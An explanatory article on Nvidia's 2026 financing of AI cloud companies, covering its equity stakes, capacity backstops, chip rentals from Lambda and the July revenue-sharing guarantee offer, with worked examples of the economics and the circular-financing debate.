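# Nvidia's 2026 revenue-sharing deals with AI clouds and the debate over circular financing

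## Why AI cloud companies struggle to pay for Nvidia's chips

Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most AI companies use to train and run their models. On 1 July 2026, it announced a new way of selling them, in which it would back smaller cloud companies that buy its chips and rent them out with its own credit, and take a share of their rental income in return. In earlier deals, Nvidia had bought shares in its customers, rented back chips it had sold them and guaranteed their leases. Critics call this pattern circular financing, and some of them see a bubble in it. Nvidia replies that many cloud companies have customers waiting but can't borrow enough to serve them.

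### What a neocloud does

A neocloud (Nvidia's term is "AI cloud") buys GPUs, installs them in a data centre and rents them out, by the hour or on contracts lasting months or years. CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda are well-known examples. McKinsey, in *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves*, counted more than 100 neoclouds worldwide, with ten to 15 operating at meaningful scale in the United States.

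Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also rent out GPUs, but as one product among many, and they can buy the chips with their own cash or cheap debt. Most neoclouds provide only the machines, and customers bring their own software. This makes a neocloud quick to set up, and McKinsey found some charging as much as 85% less than hyperscalers. It also makes the business easy to copy. McKinsey puts the typical gross margin at 55 to 65% before depreciation, and cites reports of only 14 to 16% after labour, power and depreciation. A small fall in rental prices, or more than a fifth of the chips standing idle, would wipe out the return.

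The renters include AI labs such as Anthropic, which uses CoreWeave, and start-ups such as Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI, which need chips for training and for inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests). Hyperscalers short of capacity also rent from neoclouds, because they get machines that are ready to use without taking on the debt themselves. *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a case in which Lambda borrowed about $1 billion for Nvidia chips that Microsoft will lease.

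### The financing gap

A neocloud pays for its chips up front and collects rent on them over years. Nvidia lets some buyers pay later, but in its report for the quarter to 26 July 2026 it mentioned longer payment terms only for "certain investment-grade customers" (Nvidia, 2026), meaning companies that rating agencies consider likely to repay their debts. Few neoclouds qualify, so a young one should expect to pay a deposit and then the rest around the time the chips arrive.

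An AI cloud company borrows most of the money it spends on Nvidia's chips. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that lenders typically advance 70 to 80% of the value of the chips. Lenders first want an offtake agreement, in which a customer commits to buy the capacity, usually for five years. The agreement is take-or-pay, so the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. Lenders also want that customer to have an investment-grade credit rating. If Meta signs a five-year contract, for example, the bank can rely on Meta's credit and needs to know very little about AI.

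CoreWeave paid 5.9% interest on part of a loan backed by a contract with Meta, while its ordinary five-year bonds, which had no such backing, yielded about 10%. In Nishball and colleagues' model, raising borrowing costs from 5.62% to 10% cuts a neocloud's pre-tax margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

Start-ups can't give lenders the assurance of payment they want. AI labs will sign for three years or more, but Nishball and colleagues found inference companies "completely unwilling" to commit for longer than one. A start-up funded by venture capital may not know what it will need, or be able to afford, after its next funding round. Longer contracts might not help much anyway. Nvidia wrote in its July announcement that even long-term commitments from emerging AI companies had not been enough to secure loans, presumably because banks doubt that the start-ups will still be in business to pay in year four.

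An invented example shows why the length of the contract matters. A neocloud buys $1 billion of chips, with $250 million from its shareholders and $750 million borrowed over five years at 6%. Interest and repayments come to about $178 million a year. In the first year the chips bring in $260 million after running costs. That is nearly one and a half times the loan payment, and lenders to projects with Nvidia's support ask for at least 1.3 times. But the customers signed for only one year. When they leave, the neocloud still owes about $617 million and has no contracted income. It can find new customers, but only at the market price by then. McKinsey estimates that the price of an hour on a given GPU could fall by half or more over five years, as newer chips arrive. If the neocloud's income after running costs falls at that pace, about 13% a year, it will be roughly $172 million in the fourth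 year, too little to cover the loan payment.

How fast the chips lose value is disputed. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis index in which the spot rental price of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, fell about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. Nvidia responded to such concerns in August 2026 by reporting that one-year H100 rentals had risen from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that customers were still renting the A100, a chip from 2020. Both sets of figures can be right, since Nvidia's begin in the month where Feeley's end. But a five-year loan that depends on these rental prices is risky for a lender, because they can fall by more than half in two years and then rise 38% in five months.

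Each party to a neocloud's deal also wants the others to commit first. Lenders want the neocloud to have a customer, and the customer wants evidence that the neocloud can afford its deposits. Shareholders, who would supply the deposits, want both the customer and the lender in place, and the data centre's owner is reluctant to lease out space until everything else is settled. Nishball and colleagues stress that deals do close, often because a private equity firm brings the parties together.

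Neoclouds don't lack demand, at least in 2026. Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few that still offered one-year rentals, and some of those asked customers to pay as much as the whole contract in advance. A start-up with enough cash to do so is in effect financing the chips. Nvidia told shareholders that AI clouds have "significant demand" but lack investment-grade financing. Both sources have a commercial interest here (SemiAnalysis offers data and advice to lenders), but the prepayments are hard to explain if customers are scarce.

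Lenders have relaxed their terms a little. In August 2026 CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years, although the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). In exchange, CoreWeave itself guaranteed the loan, which covers 70% of the cost of the GPUs, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (2026). Smaller companies still depend on their customers' credit. In October Lambda borrowed $1.0 billion at 6.78%, with an investment-grade rating from Moody's, backed by contracts with two investment-grade customers, according to Global Data Center Hub's *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (2026). Later that month Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial income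 from outside AI data centres. Lambda's loan suggests that he overstated this, though it is probably close to true for neoclouds whose customers are all start-ups.

### Four ways a supplier can help a customer buy

A supplier with plenty of cash and a good credit rating can help customers cover the shortfall. Any such help counts as vendor financing, but the forms differ considerably in when money changes hands and who bears any loss.

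| Form of support | When cash moves | Who bears the loss if things go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Loan or longer payment terms | The supplier lends cash, or ships now and collects later | The supplier, for whatever the customer still owes |
| Share purchase | The supplier pays the customer at the start | The supplier, up to the price of its shares; lenders get their money back first |
| Promise to rent capacity (a backstop) | Only if the customer can't rent the chips to others | The supplier, for capacity it pays for and can neither use nor resell |
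| Guarantee to a lender or landlord | Only if the customer defaults | The supplier, up to a cap, less anything it recovers |

Nvidia uses all four. Its customers owed it $63.1 billion in July 2026, up from $38.5 billion six months earlier. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, calculated that the average time to collect payment had risen from 45 to 60 days, and argued that Nvidia was funding the buyers who made up for slower growth among hyperscalers. Nvidia attributes the increase to longer payment terms for investment-grade customers. If that is right, the increase has little to do with start-up clouds, which mostly get the kinds of help listed in the other three rows.

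Nvidia's most direct way to help a neocloud pay for chips is to buy its shares. The neocloud never has to repay the money, and can use it for the 20 to 30% of the chip price that lenders won't cover. In July 2026, Nvidia held $99 billion of equity investments in neoclouds, AI developers and other companies, and had committed another $25 billion.

A backstop costs Nvidia nothing on the day it signs. It lets the bank rely on Nvidia's credit rating instead of a hyperscaler's, while the neocloud rents to start-ups on short contracts. Nvidia had made $36 billion of these commitments by 26 July, typically for six years. Under the July offer, it also collects part of the rent above a threshold. The backstop mainly protects the lender. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a neocloud forced to rent everything to Nvidia at the guaranteed price would cover its debt payments, but its owners' return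 would be roughly zero or slightly negative.

Guarantees work similarly for leases and power bills. Nvidia reports its maximum gross exposure, which is the most it could have to pay before recovering anything, not the loss it expects. For AI clouds' data-centre leases, the maximum was $3.5 billion. A single set of guarantees that Nvidia signed for OpenAI's leases in August 2026 is capped at $105 billion. Under a newer variant, the residual-value guarantee, Nvidia would make up the difference if the equipment were worth less than an agreed amount at a later date.

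### What "circular financing" means

Fortune (2025) described circular deals as ones in which Nvidia "invests in, or lends money to, its own customers". The money often passes through a third company. Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer. The developer pays the $10 billion to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends $7 billion of it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia reports $7 billion of sales and, at its recent gross margin of 75%, $5.25 billion of gross profit. It doesn't count the $10 billion as a cost because it received shares in exchange. But after paying $1.75 billion to make the chips, Nvidia has $4.75 billion less cash than it started with, and whether the deal was a good one depends on what the shares turn out to be worth. IDC (2026), a market research firm, therefore calls the resulting revenue growth "real but not cleanly separable from investment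 activity".

People who complain about circularity mean one of two things by it, and the evidence for one says little about the other.

One complaint is that the sales wouldn't exist without the supplier's money. The economics writer Noah Smith addressed this soon after Nvidia announced a plan to invest in OpenAI in September 2025, in a column that Asia Times republished. He distinguishes round-tripping, in which two start-ups buy advertising from each other so that both can report revenue without gaining a customer, from vendor finance, in which a company such as General Motors lends people money to buy cars they really want. Smith considers Nvidia's deals vendor finance because OpenAI needs chips for its business and the payments for them go only one way. A Financial Times column, *Nvidia's chips may be novel, but its 'circular financing' isn't*, also describes the deals as old-fashioned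 vendor financing.

That deals with the suspicion of sham sales, but it doesn't show that the sales would have happened without Nvidia's support. Nvidia told shareholders that its support should let AI clouds deploy "incremental" Nvidia equipment, which implies that some sales to neoclouds depend on it. Nishball and colleagues, who are friendly to the scheme, say there would be no cluster without the backstop. So on a literal reading the charge is true of the July offer, and what matters is whether customers rent the chips. A supplier might also press a customer it supports to buy more than it needs. Morningstar considered this conceivable for CoreWeave but noted that Nvidia has an incentive not to do it, since it has to pay for any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell.

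The other complaint is about losses that would all come at once. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) presents this as a worry about the whole financial system. If a customer in which Nvidia owns shares fails, Nvidia loses both its investment and the future sales. Smith grants this but doubts that it changes much. Nearly all of Nvidia's revenue already depends on AI, so an AI crash would be a disaster for it with or without the deals, and owning stakes in many companies makes it less dependent on any one of them.

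The argument works better for shares than for guarantees. In a crash, a shareholder loses money it has already spent, but a company that has promised to rent unsold chips or pay a tenant's lease would have to find new cash just when its own chip sales were falling.

### Why Nvidia wants these customers

Nvidia could avoid all this by selling only to companies that can pay, but there are few of them. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Unlike neoclouds, Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, which gives them an alternative when they negotiate with Nvidia and may eventually let them buy less from it. Nishball and colleagues list a wider base of buyers among the main aims of the backstop programme, and McKinsey describes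 chipmakers deliberately seeding neoclouds to spread their revenue and make buyers compete.

However, a neocloud spreads Nvidia's risk only if it serves customers Nvidia doesn't already depend on. McKinsey found that some neoclouds get more than half of their revenue from one or two customers, and Nvidia says its sales to AI clouds and other businesses grew partly because hyperscalers use AI clouds. When Lambda buys chips for Microsoft to lease, Nvidia sells to Lambda but still depends on Microsoft's demand for computing. To reach other users, Nvidia needs neoclouds that rent to start-ups and ordinary companies on short contracts, but banks are least willing to finance those neoclouds.

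## CoreWeave and Lambda: Nvidia as investor in and tenant of its own customers

Nvidia's early deals with neoclouds did little for those that banks were least willing to finance. Its main partner was CoreWeave, an American company that earned 67% of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft, according to the annual report excerpted in *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*. Nvidia bought shares in CoreWeave and promised to pay for computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell. Nvidia also rented back chips that Lambda had bought, and took a stake in Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam.

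### Nvidia's stake in CoreWeave

Nvidia first bought shares in CoreWeave in 2023 and bought more when CoreWeave went public in March 2025. In January 2026 it made a much larger purchase, paying $2 billion for about 23 million shares at $87.20 each.

CoreWeave uses only Nvidia GPUs, because its contracts with customers require them. At the end of 2025 it owned technology equipment that had cost $20.9 billion, up from $9.1 billion a year earlier. Most of this equipment was Nvidia GPUs and the servers that house them. CoreWeave buys many of the servers from manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro, so its accounts don't show how much of the money goes to Nvidia.

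Nvidia's investment paid for only a small part of these chips, which makes the charge of circularity less serious. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (2026), in the first nine months of 2026 CoreWeave took on a net $25.9 billion of debt, collected $3.5 billion in customer prepayments and sold $3.0 billion of shares privately. Nvidia's $2 billion was about 6% of the total, or about 8% if we exclude the $8.0 billion that banks and funds lent against particular customer contracts. The investment may also have reassured other investors, which is harder to measure.

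By 4 December 2026 CoreWeave's shares had fallen to about $48, going by the figures in Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (2026), so Nvidia had lost about $900 million on paper on the $2 billion of shares it bought in January. CoreWeave planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026 on chips, buildings and other equipment, according to Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026). If Nvidia's investment led to chip orders worth even a tenth of that, its gross profit on them would be nearly $3 billion, more than the $2 billion it could lose on the shares.

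### The promise to pay for unsold capacity

On 9 September 2025 Nvidia signed an order form, with an initial value of $6.3 billion, that obliges it until 13 April 2032 to buy any capacity CoreWeave can't sell to its own customers. The master services agreement, the general contract under which Nvidia places orders with CoreWeave, dates from April 2023, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) describes the deal as "first announced in April 2023", but the obligation to pay for unsold capacity comes from the 2025 order form.

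Nvidia could lose up to $6.3 billion on this promise, minus whatever the idle machines are worth to it. In return, it gets a customer that can keep ordering chips with less fear of being unable to rent them out.

Nvidia gave a different reason, telling Bloomberg that the agreement guarantees computing capacity will be in place when needed. The terms make this doubtful, because CoreWeave sells to its own customers first and would have little capacity left in a shortage, when Nvidia would most want it. Sacra's description of Nvidia as a "demand insurer" fits the terms better. Barclays also saw the agreement as a backstop, and thought Nvidia was spending the money to depend less on its largest customers, according to Particle.news' *CoreWeave Rallies on $6.3 Billion Nvidia Backstop for Unsold Cloud Capacity*. CoreWeave's shares rose 5 to 8% on the day it disclosed the order.

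CoreWeave has many customers, but its $6.3 billion agreement with Nvidia insures it against having too few. *NVIDIA Signs $6.3 Billion Cloud Computing Deal With CoreWeave* quotes a CoreWeave spokesperson as saying that the agreement reflected "the scale, trust, and pivotal role" of the company, which doesn't explain why it needed the insurance. A better explanation is that its customers' contracts are too short. The contracts behind CoreWeave's August 2026 loan average about three years, so many of them will end well before the Nvidia agreement does in April 2032.

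Nvidia's $6.3 billion backstop for unsold capacity matters less to CoreWeave now than it did at signing. Spread evenly to 2032, it comes to about $240 million a quarter, which was about 18% of CoreWeave's revenue in the quarter when it signed but less than 7% a year later. CoreWeave's growth also weakens Morningstar's argument that the backstop discourages Nvidia from pushing too many chips on the company. Once Nvidia owes the full $6.3 billion, further unsold capacity costs it nothing more unless the companies raise that limit, and CoreWeave now spends about six times that limit in a year.

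Neither company appears to have reported a payment under the backstop. In August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, described its capacity as "sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity*). Customers with committed contracts supplied 98% of its revenue in the quarter to September. Both suggest that Nvidia had little capacity to buy, but they don't rule out a purchase. CoreWeave gives separate figures only for customers that supply at least 10% of its revenue, and purchases of $240 million a quarter would fall below that threshold.

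### CoreWeave's customers and lenders by late 2026

CoreWeave depends less on a single customer than it did. Its largest customer supplied 67% of revenue in the September 2025 quarter. A year later the largest supplied 30% and the next largest 24%, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026). Sean warns against reading these figures as one buyer's decline from 67% to 24%, because CoreWeave identifies customers by letters that it may reassign from one report to the next. The largest customer's share of CoreWeave's contracts for future work had already fallen from about 85% to 35% during 2025, the company told investors on the call summarised in BitcoinMiningStock's *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*.

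Having more customers doesn't necessarily make CoreWeave easier to finance. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $14.2 billion with Meta and up to about $22.4 billion with OpenAI. Meta has an investment-grade rating and OpenAI doesn't, and CoreWeave named OpenAI in its annual report as an example of a customer that might not pay. Two loan documents examined in Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) let CoreWeave borrow up to 90 cents on the dollar against a contract with an investment-grade customer, but only 75 cents against other contracts, including those with AI labs. Under those terms, CoreWeave must find at least 25 cents elsewhere for each dollar it spends to serve OpenAI, compared with ten for Meta. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI, so CoreWeave's OpenAI contracts do little to spread Nvidia's risk.

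CoreWeave's borrowing costs fell until the summer of 2026. It pays an effective rate of 15% on its first chip-backed loan, from 2023, 10% on one from 2024 and 9% on one from September 2025. The March 2026 loan against its Meta contract cost 5.9%. CoreWeave's landlords benefited too. Stan (2026) reported in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* that Applied Digital, which was building a data centre for CoreWeave, sold bonds at 7% in June, down from 10% the previous November.

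The trend then reversed. In September the backers of another data centre, in Virginia and let entirely to CoreWeave, had to pay 9.25%, about 2.7 percentage points more than the average for bonds with the same rating, according to Zhao Ying's *AI算力融资正被重新定价* (2026). The rating agency S&P called reliance on one financially weak tenant a key risk. Bonds that CoreWeave itself had issued in June at 9.675% were yielding about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). A bond's yield rises when its price falls. CoreWeave doesn't pay the extra on its existing bonds, but it would have to offer a similar rate on new ones.

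That same week Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that "their cost of capital is actually decreasing". Cape Fear Advisors compared the remark with CoreWeave's filings. Huang had a point over a three-year period, at least for loans backed by customer contracts, but even those loans had become more expensive over the previous few months. In December, according to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave announced a second loan on a contract with Meta at 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate, up from the 2.25 points it had paid in March.

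In November CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said that at current yields the company didn't intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent level through 2027. It plans to rely on loans against contracts, supplier credit, its own cash flow and customer prepayments, and it expected about $9 billion in prepayments within three months. Its debt had more than doubled since the end of 2025, to $46.9 billion. Interest for the quarter was $846 million, up from $310 million a year earlier, Dina reported. That was about 23% of revenue in both quarters. But operating income, the profit before interest and tax, was only $207 million, about a quarter of the interest bill, and one analyst called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business".

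None of this shows a clear effect from the backstop. CoreWeave's borrowing costs were falling before Nvidia signed it, and the cheap loan in March relied on Meta's promise to pay. CoreWeave's bonds fell when investors lost confidence in the autumn of 2026, even though the backstop still had more than five years to run. CoreWeave had $46.9 billion of debt, so a promise of $6.3 billion spread over several years could protect lenders from only a small part of their possible losses.

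### Renting chips back from Lambda

In the summer of 2025 Nvidia agreed to rent 10,000 of its own GPUs from Lambda for four years, for $1.3 billion, and another 8,000 for $200 million. The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms, citing one person with direct knowledge of the deals. The length of the smaller deal wasn't specified, as TipRanks' *Nvidia inks $1.5B deal with Lambda to rent chips* notes, though headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia signs $1.5 billion deal with cloud startup Lambda* apply the four-year term to all 18,000 GPUs.

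Reports also disagree about whether Nvidia rented single GPUs or whole servers, which commonly hold eight. Deep News' *NVIDIA Invests $1.5 Billion to Rent GPU Servers* (2025) reports 10,000 servers, but the price suggests single GPUs. Paying $1.3 billion over four years for 10,000 GPUs works out to about $3.70 per GPU per hour. For 10,000 eight-GPU servers, it would be about 46 cents, far below the roughly $1.70 per hour that an H100 cost to rent in October 2025.

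Nvidia was paying $3.70 an hour per GPU, more than twice the going rate for an H100. The reports don't name the model, so Nvidia may have rented newer, more expensive chips or overpaid to help a customer. The other 8,000 GPUs would cost about $2.85 an hour if Nvidia rented them for one year, or 71 cents for four years. Tom's Hardware guesses that these GPUs are older or less powerful.

Deep News called the arrangement the latest example of Nvidia's "circular" financing. Nvidia had already invested in Lambda, Lambda had bought Nvidia's chips, and now Nvidia was paying to use them. However, Nvidia seems to have had work for the chips, since its own researchers use them, according to Sacra's *No side quests for Lambda*. RCR Wireless' *Nvidia strikes $1.5B deal to lease back GPUs from Lambda* presents the rental as a sign of how scarce the chips were and as support for smaller rivals to the hyperscalers.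 Nvidia could have wanted both to get computing power and to support those rivals. If it needed the computing and paid a market price, it was an ordinary customer, even though it had made the chips.

The Lambda rental differs from the CoreWeave backstop in that Nvidia expects to pay the full $1.5 billion. It already had the revenue from selling the chips, and the rent reduces its profit over the following years. If Nvidia stops needing the machines or rental prices fall, it will have overpaid for computing. If Lambda fails, Nvidia could also lose its investment in the company and, for a time, the use of the machines.

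Nvidia became Lambda's largest customer just as Lambda was preparing to go public, and Deep News described the contracts as a foundation for the listing. The contracts should also have helped Lambda borrow, given Nvidia's credit, although none of these reports identifies a loan secured on them. A cautious investor might have discounted the revenue because it came from Lambda's own supplier and shareholder. Lambda has since signed a multibillion-dollar contract with Microsoft that doesn't raise this concern.

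### Nebius: shares without a backstop

In March 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $2 billion in Nebius, which grew out of the Russian internet company Yandex. Nvidia bought warrants that it can exchange for 21,065,936 shares at almost no further cost, according to The Next Web's *NVIDIA invests $2 billion in Nebius* (2026). It paid about $95 a share, close to the market price before the announcement, and agreed not to sell for six months. The money was to help Nebius install more than 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by the end of 2030, which Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026) compared to the power used by about 3.8 million homes.

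Neither report mentions a promise by Nvidia to rent capacity from Nebius or to guarantee its debts. If the investment is the whole arrangement, Nvidia can lose at most the $2 billion it put in, not counting lost future chip sales. Nebius's shares rose about 15% on the news, to $110.82, which made Nvidia's stake worth about $2.3 billion on the first day.

Bloomberg wrote that Nvidia "continues to pour money into companies that buy its chips", but the sums were still modest, at about $12 billion for the January investment in CoreWeave, the backstop, the Lambda rentals and the Nebius stake combined. By October 2026 The Information was calling Nvidia "something of a central bank" for neoclouds, and its headline, *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, gave a total about 14 times as large.

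## The July 2026 offer: how the guarantee and the revenue share work

In the summer of 2026 Nvidia began offering smaller AI clouds the promise it had made to CoreWeave, but now charged for it. A cloud that takes the offer buys Nvidia's chips at the normal price, mostly with borrowed money. Nvidia promises to pay for a minimum amount of the cloud's capacity, typically for six years, if nobody else rents it. In return, Nvidia takes a share of the rent above that minimum. Sharon AI, an Australian AI cloud, described the arrangement on 12 June when it announced the first such deal. On 1 July Nvidia presented the arrangement as a general "revenue-sharing and credit-support model".

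AMD, a rival GPU maker, made similar promises before Nvidia did. Nishball and colleagues report that since 2025 AMD has offered to rent back capacity that its cloud customers can't sell, provided they buy more of its chips. They mention no revenue share in AMD's version.

### From the chip order to the rent

A neocloud negotiates a floor with Nvidia, the price Nvidia would pay to rent the chips in each of the six years. It can take that agreement to lenders who would otherwise want a contract with a company like Meta, and it raises the rest of the money from shareholders. It then pays Nvidia for the chips around the time they arrive. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors in August that "we're not making loans" and that outside capital funds these purchases (NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026)).

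Once the machines are running, the cloud can rent them to start-ups for a month or a year at whatever price it can get. If it can't find enough customers, it can supply the capacity to Nvidia at the agreed price. According to NVIDIA's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026), AI clouds can later "unilaterally stop providing to us" that capacity and sell it to other customers at better rates. So, as with CoreWeave, Nvidia can't count on having the capacity in a shortage.

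Kress described the guarantee as covering "a portion of the facility's capacity", so the cloud's owners and lenders bear the risk on the rest. The guarantee also does little for a lender if the cloud opens its data centre a year late or can't keep the machines working, because Nvidia would then have no capacity to pay for. To estimate what lenders charge for this kind of risk, Nishball and colleagues use CoreWeave's loan against its Meta contract, which cost about 0.9 percentage points more than Meta's own bonds. They expect loans backed by Nvidia's promise to cost more than the 5.9% CoreWeave paid on that loan, but less than the roughly 10% it pays on its unsecured bonds.

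Kress also said that lenders underwrite every deal "on its own merits", which is only partly right. Lenders do examine how well a neocloud runs its machines and who its customers are, and Nishball and colleagues say the best lenders now do this more carefully than before. But lenders decide how much to lend by assuming that the customers don't come and Nvidia has to pay. A cloud that could borrow enough on its own merits would have no reason to give Nvidia part of its rental income.

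### Two errors in the early coverage

Nvidia generally expects clouds to pay for chips shortly after delivery, and few neoclouds qualify for its longer terms. In written comments quoted in Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia financial results for Q226 FY27*, Kress referred to revenue from the "upfront infrastructure sale". A cloud spreads the cost over several years by repaying a bank loan. The Next Web's *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (2026) reported that clouds would get chips in exchange for a share of later revenue, "rather than paying the full cost upfront". That is wrong about the clouds, though it describes the start-ups that rent the chips reasonably well.

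The same article said Nvidia's arrangement keeps the exposure with the clouds "instead of on its own books". Nvidia doesn't record the promise as a debt, but it owes the money if the capacity goes unsold, and it lists the $36 billion of commitments in the notes to its accounts. None of these commitments falls due before fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027.

The Next Web warned that a slump would hurt Nvidia twice, through lower chip sales and a smaller share of rents. The guarantee adds a third and more serious loss, because Nvidia would have to pay for unsold capacity, whereas a smaller share of rents would only reduce its income. As Gerut (2026) correctly explained in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, Nvidia guarantees a minimum, which satisfies the banks, and takes a cut above it.

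### What Nvidia gains or loses in a year

A simple formula captures the exchange. Let R be the rent that the cloud earns from other customers in a year, M the minimum that Nvidia has guaranteed, and s Nvidia's share of the rent above the minimum. Leaving aside the profit on the chips, Nvidia's result for the year is:

s × max(R − M, 0) − max(M − R, 0)

The expression max(R − M, 0) is the amount by which R exceeds M, or zero if it doesn't. When R is above M, Nvidia receives a fraction of the excess, which is the first half of the formula. When R is below M, Nvidia pays the whole shortfall, which is the second half.

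Nvidia hasn't disclosed s or M, and both values may differ between contracts because each cloud negotiates its own terms. The best clue to M is the total of about $4.9 billion that Sharon AI published for its deal, from which Nishball and colleagues calculate an average floor of about $2.33 per GPU per hour. Nvidia will receive a share of revenue only "if certain criteria are met".

In a hypothetical example, a neocloud pays $500 million for complete systems containing 10,000 chips, and $400 million of that goes to Nvidia. At its recent gross margin of 75%, Nvidia makes $300 million in gross profit. Nvidia guarantees the cloud $150 million a year for six years and takes 20% of any rent above that.

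If the chips rent for $3 an hour and customers use them 80% of the time, the cloud earns about $210 million a year. Nvidia gets a fifth of the $60 million above the minimum, or $12 million. If the price falls to $2 and usage drops to 60%, the cloud earns about $105 million and Nvidia has to pay the $45 million shortfall.

| | Strong market | Weak market | No customers at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent from other customers, per year | $210 million | $105 million | $0 |
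| Nvidia's gain or loss, per year | +$12 million | −$45 million | −$150 million |
| Over six years | +$72 million | −$270 million | −$900 million |
| Including $300 million gross profit on the chips | +$372 million | +$30 million | −$600 million |

Six weak years would cost Nvidia $270 million, nearly all of its gross profit on the chips. Nvidia would lose money on the whole deal if the cloud's rental income averaged less than $100 million a year, for instance if each chip was rented 60% of the time at less than $1.90 an hour.

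The deal makes sense for Nvidia mainly because it helps the company sell chips. On its own, the revenue share is poor payment for the guarantee. An ordinary insurer collects premiums every year, including years when it pays claims, but Nvidia collects its share only when there is no claim. If the strong and weak markets in the example were the only possibilities, the strong one would have to occur almost four years in five for the revenue share to cover Nvidia's payments under the guarantee. With a 40% share, it would have to occur about two years in three.

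Even the $300 million may overstate what Nvidia gains. Kress told investors that customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in fiscal 2028, but that Nvidia could supply only enough chips for growth of about 70%. If another buyer would have taken the same 10,000 chips with no guarantee, supporting the neocloud adds no profit in the short run. Nvidia would accept the risk in return for a wider set of customers and, at best, $12 million a year. That could still be worthwhile, because a neocloud that grows now may buy more chips once they are no longer scarce. Kress expected the shortage to last at least until fiscal 2028 ends in January 2028, and most six-year guarantees will run well beyond that.

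On the other hand, the formula treats everything Nvidia pays as lost, even though Nvidia gets computing capacity in return. Nvidia has separately committed $29 billion to renting cloud capacity, which it uses to develop its own AI models and software for self-driving cars. It could do some of that work on a neocloud's idle chips. The savings would depend on the market price of that capacity, which would probably be low, since Nvidia would be paying the floor because the chips were hard to rent to anyone else.

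The way a contract counts idle chips could matter as much as the percentages. The formula uses the cloud's total rent for the year, but a contract might apply the minimum to each chip separately. Spread over every hour of the year, the $150 million minimum comes to $1.71 per chip per hour. Suppose Nvidia had to pay that amount for each idle hour and received 20% of any rent above it for each rented hour. In the strong market, with a fifth of the hours idle, Nvidia would pay about $30 million and receive $18 million, so it would lose $12 million instead of gaining $12 million. Nvidia could avoid this by covering only part of the capacity, as Kress described. If it guaranteed the same $150 million on just 80% of the chips, a data centre that was 80% full would trigger no payment.

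The guarantee can also weaken the cloud's incentive to find customers. Above the minimum, the cloud in the example keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar of rent. Below it, each extra dollar from a start-up reduces Nvidia's payment by a dollar, so the cloud has $150 million whether it finds $50 million of business or $140 million. A cloud that doesn't expect to pass the minimum therefore has no financial reason to look for more customers, unless the contract requires it to.

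### "Paid twice"

Kress told investors that under this model "we get paid twice", once when Nvidia sells the hardware and again through its share of the rent. She said the second payment could bring in billions of dollars over the medium to long term.

That is plausible on SemiAnalysis's numbers. In Nishball and colleagues' main scenario, Nvidia receives about 18% of all the rent over six years. Since its share is 40% of the rent above a floor that averages $2.36 an hour, the average rent would be roughly $4.30 an hour. Nvidia would get about 77 cents of that, equal to a third of the floor. If all $36 billion of Nvidia's commitments had similar terms and the market stayed strong, its share would come to about $12 billion over six years. That would still be small for a company with revenue of $96.2 billion in the July quarter alone.

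The phrase is accurate for a strong market, but it leaves out what Nvidia gives in exchange. The first payment is the ordinary price of the chips. Nvidia gets the second for taking on a risk that banks declined to bear alone. In a weak market, Nvidia pays the cloud instead.

### How the minimum increases the loan

When Nvidia's guarantee backs a loan, lenders want the guaranteed income, after running costs, to be at least 1.3 times the loan payments. If power, space and staff at the invented data centre cost $50 million a year, the guaranteed $150 million leaves $100 million, enough to support annual loan payments of up to about $77 million. Over six years at 7% interest, the cloud could borrow about $367 million, or 73% of the cost of the systems, which is within lenders' usual range.

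Without the promise, a lender might plan for the weak market, in which the cloud earns $105 million. After running costs, the cloud would have $55 million left, enough to support loan payments of about $42 million. At the same interest rate, those payments would cover a loan of roughly $202 million, so the owners would have to put in $298 million instead of $133 million. A lender that counted only signed long-term contracts might refuse to lend at all.

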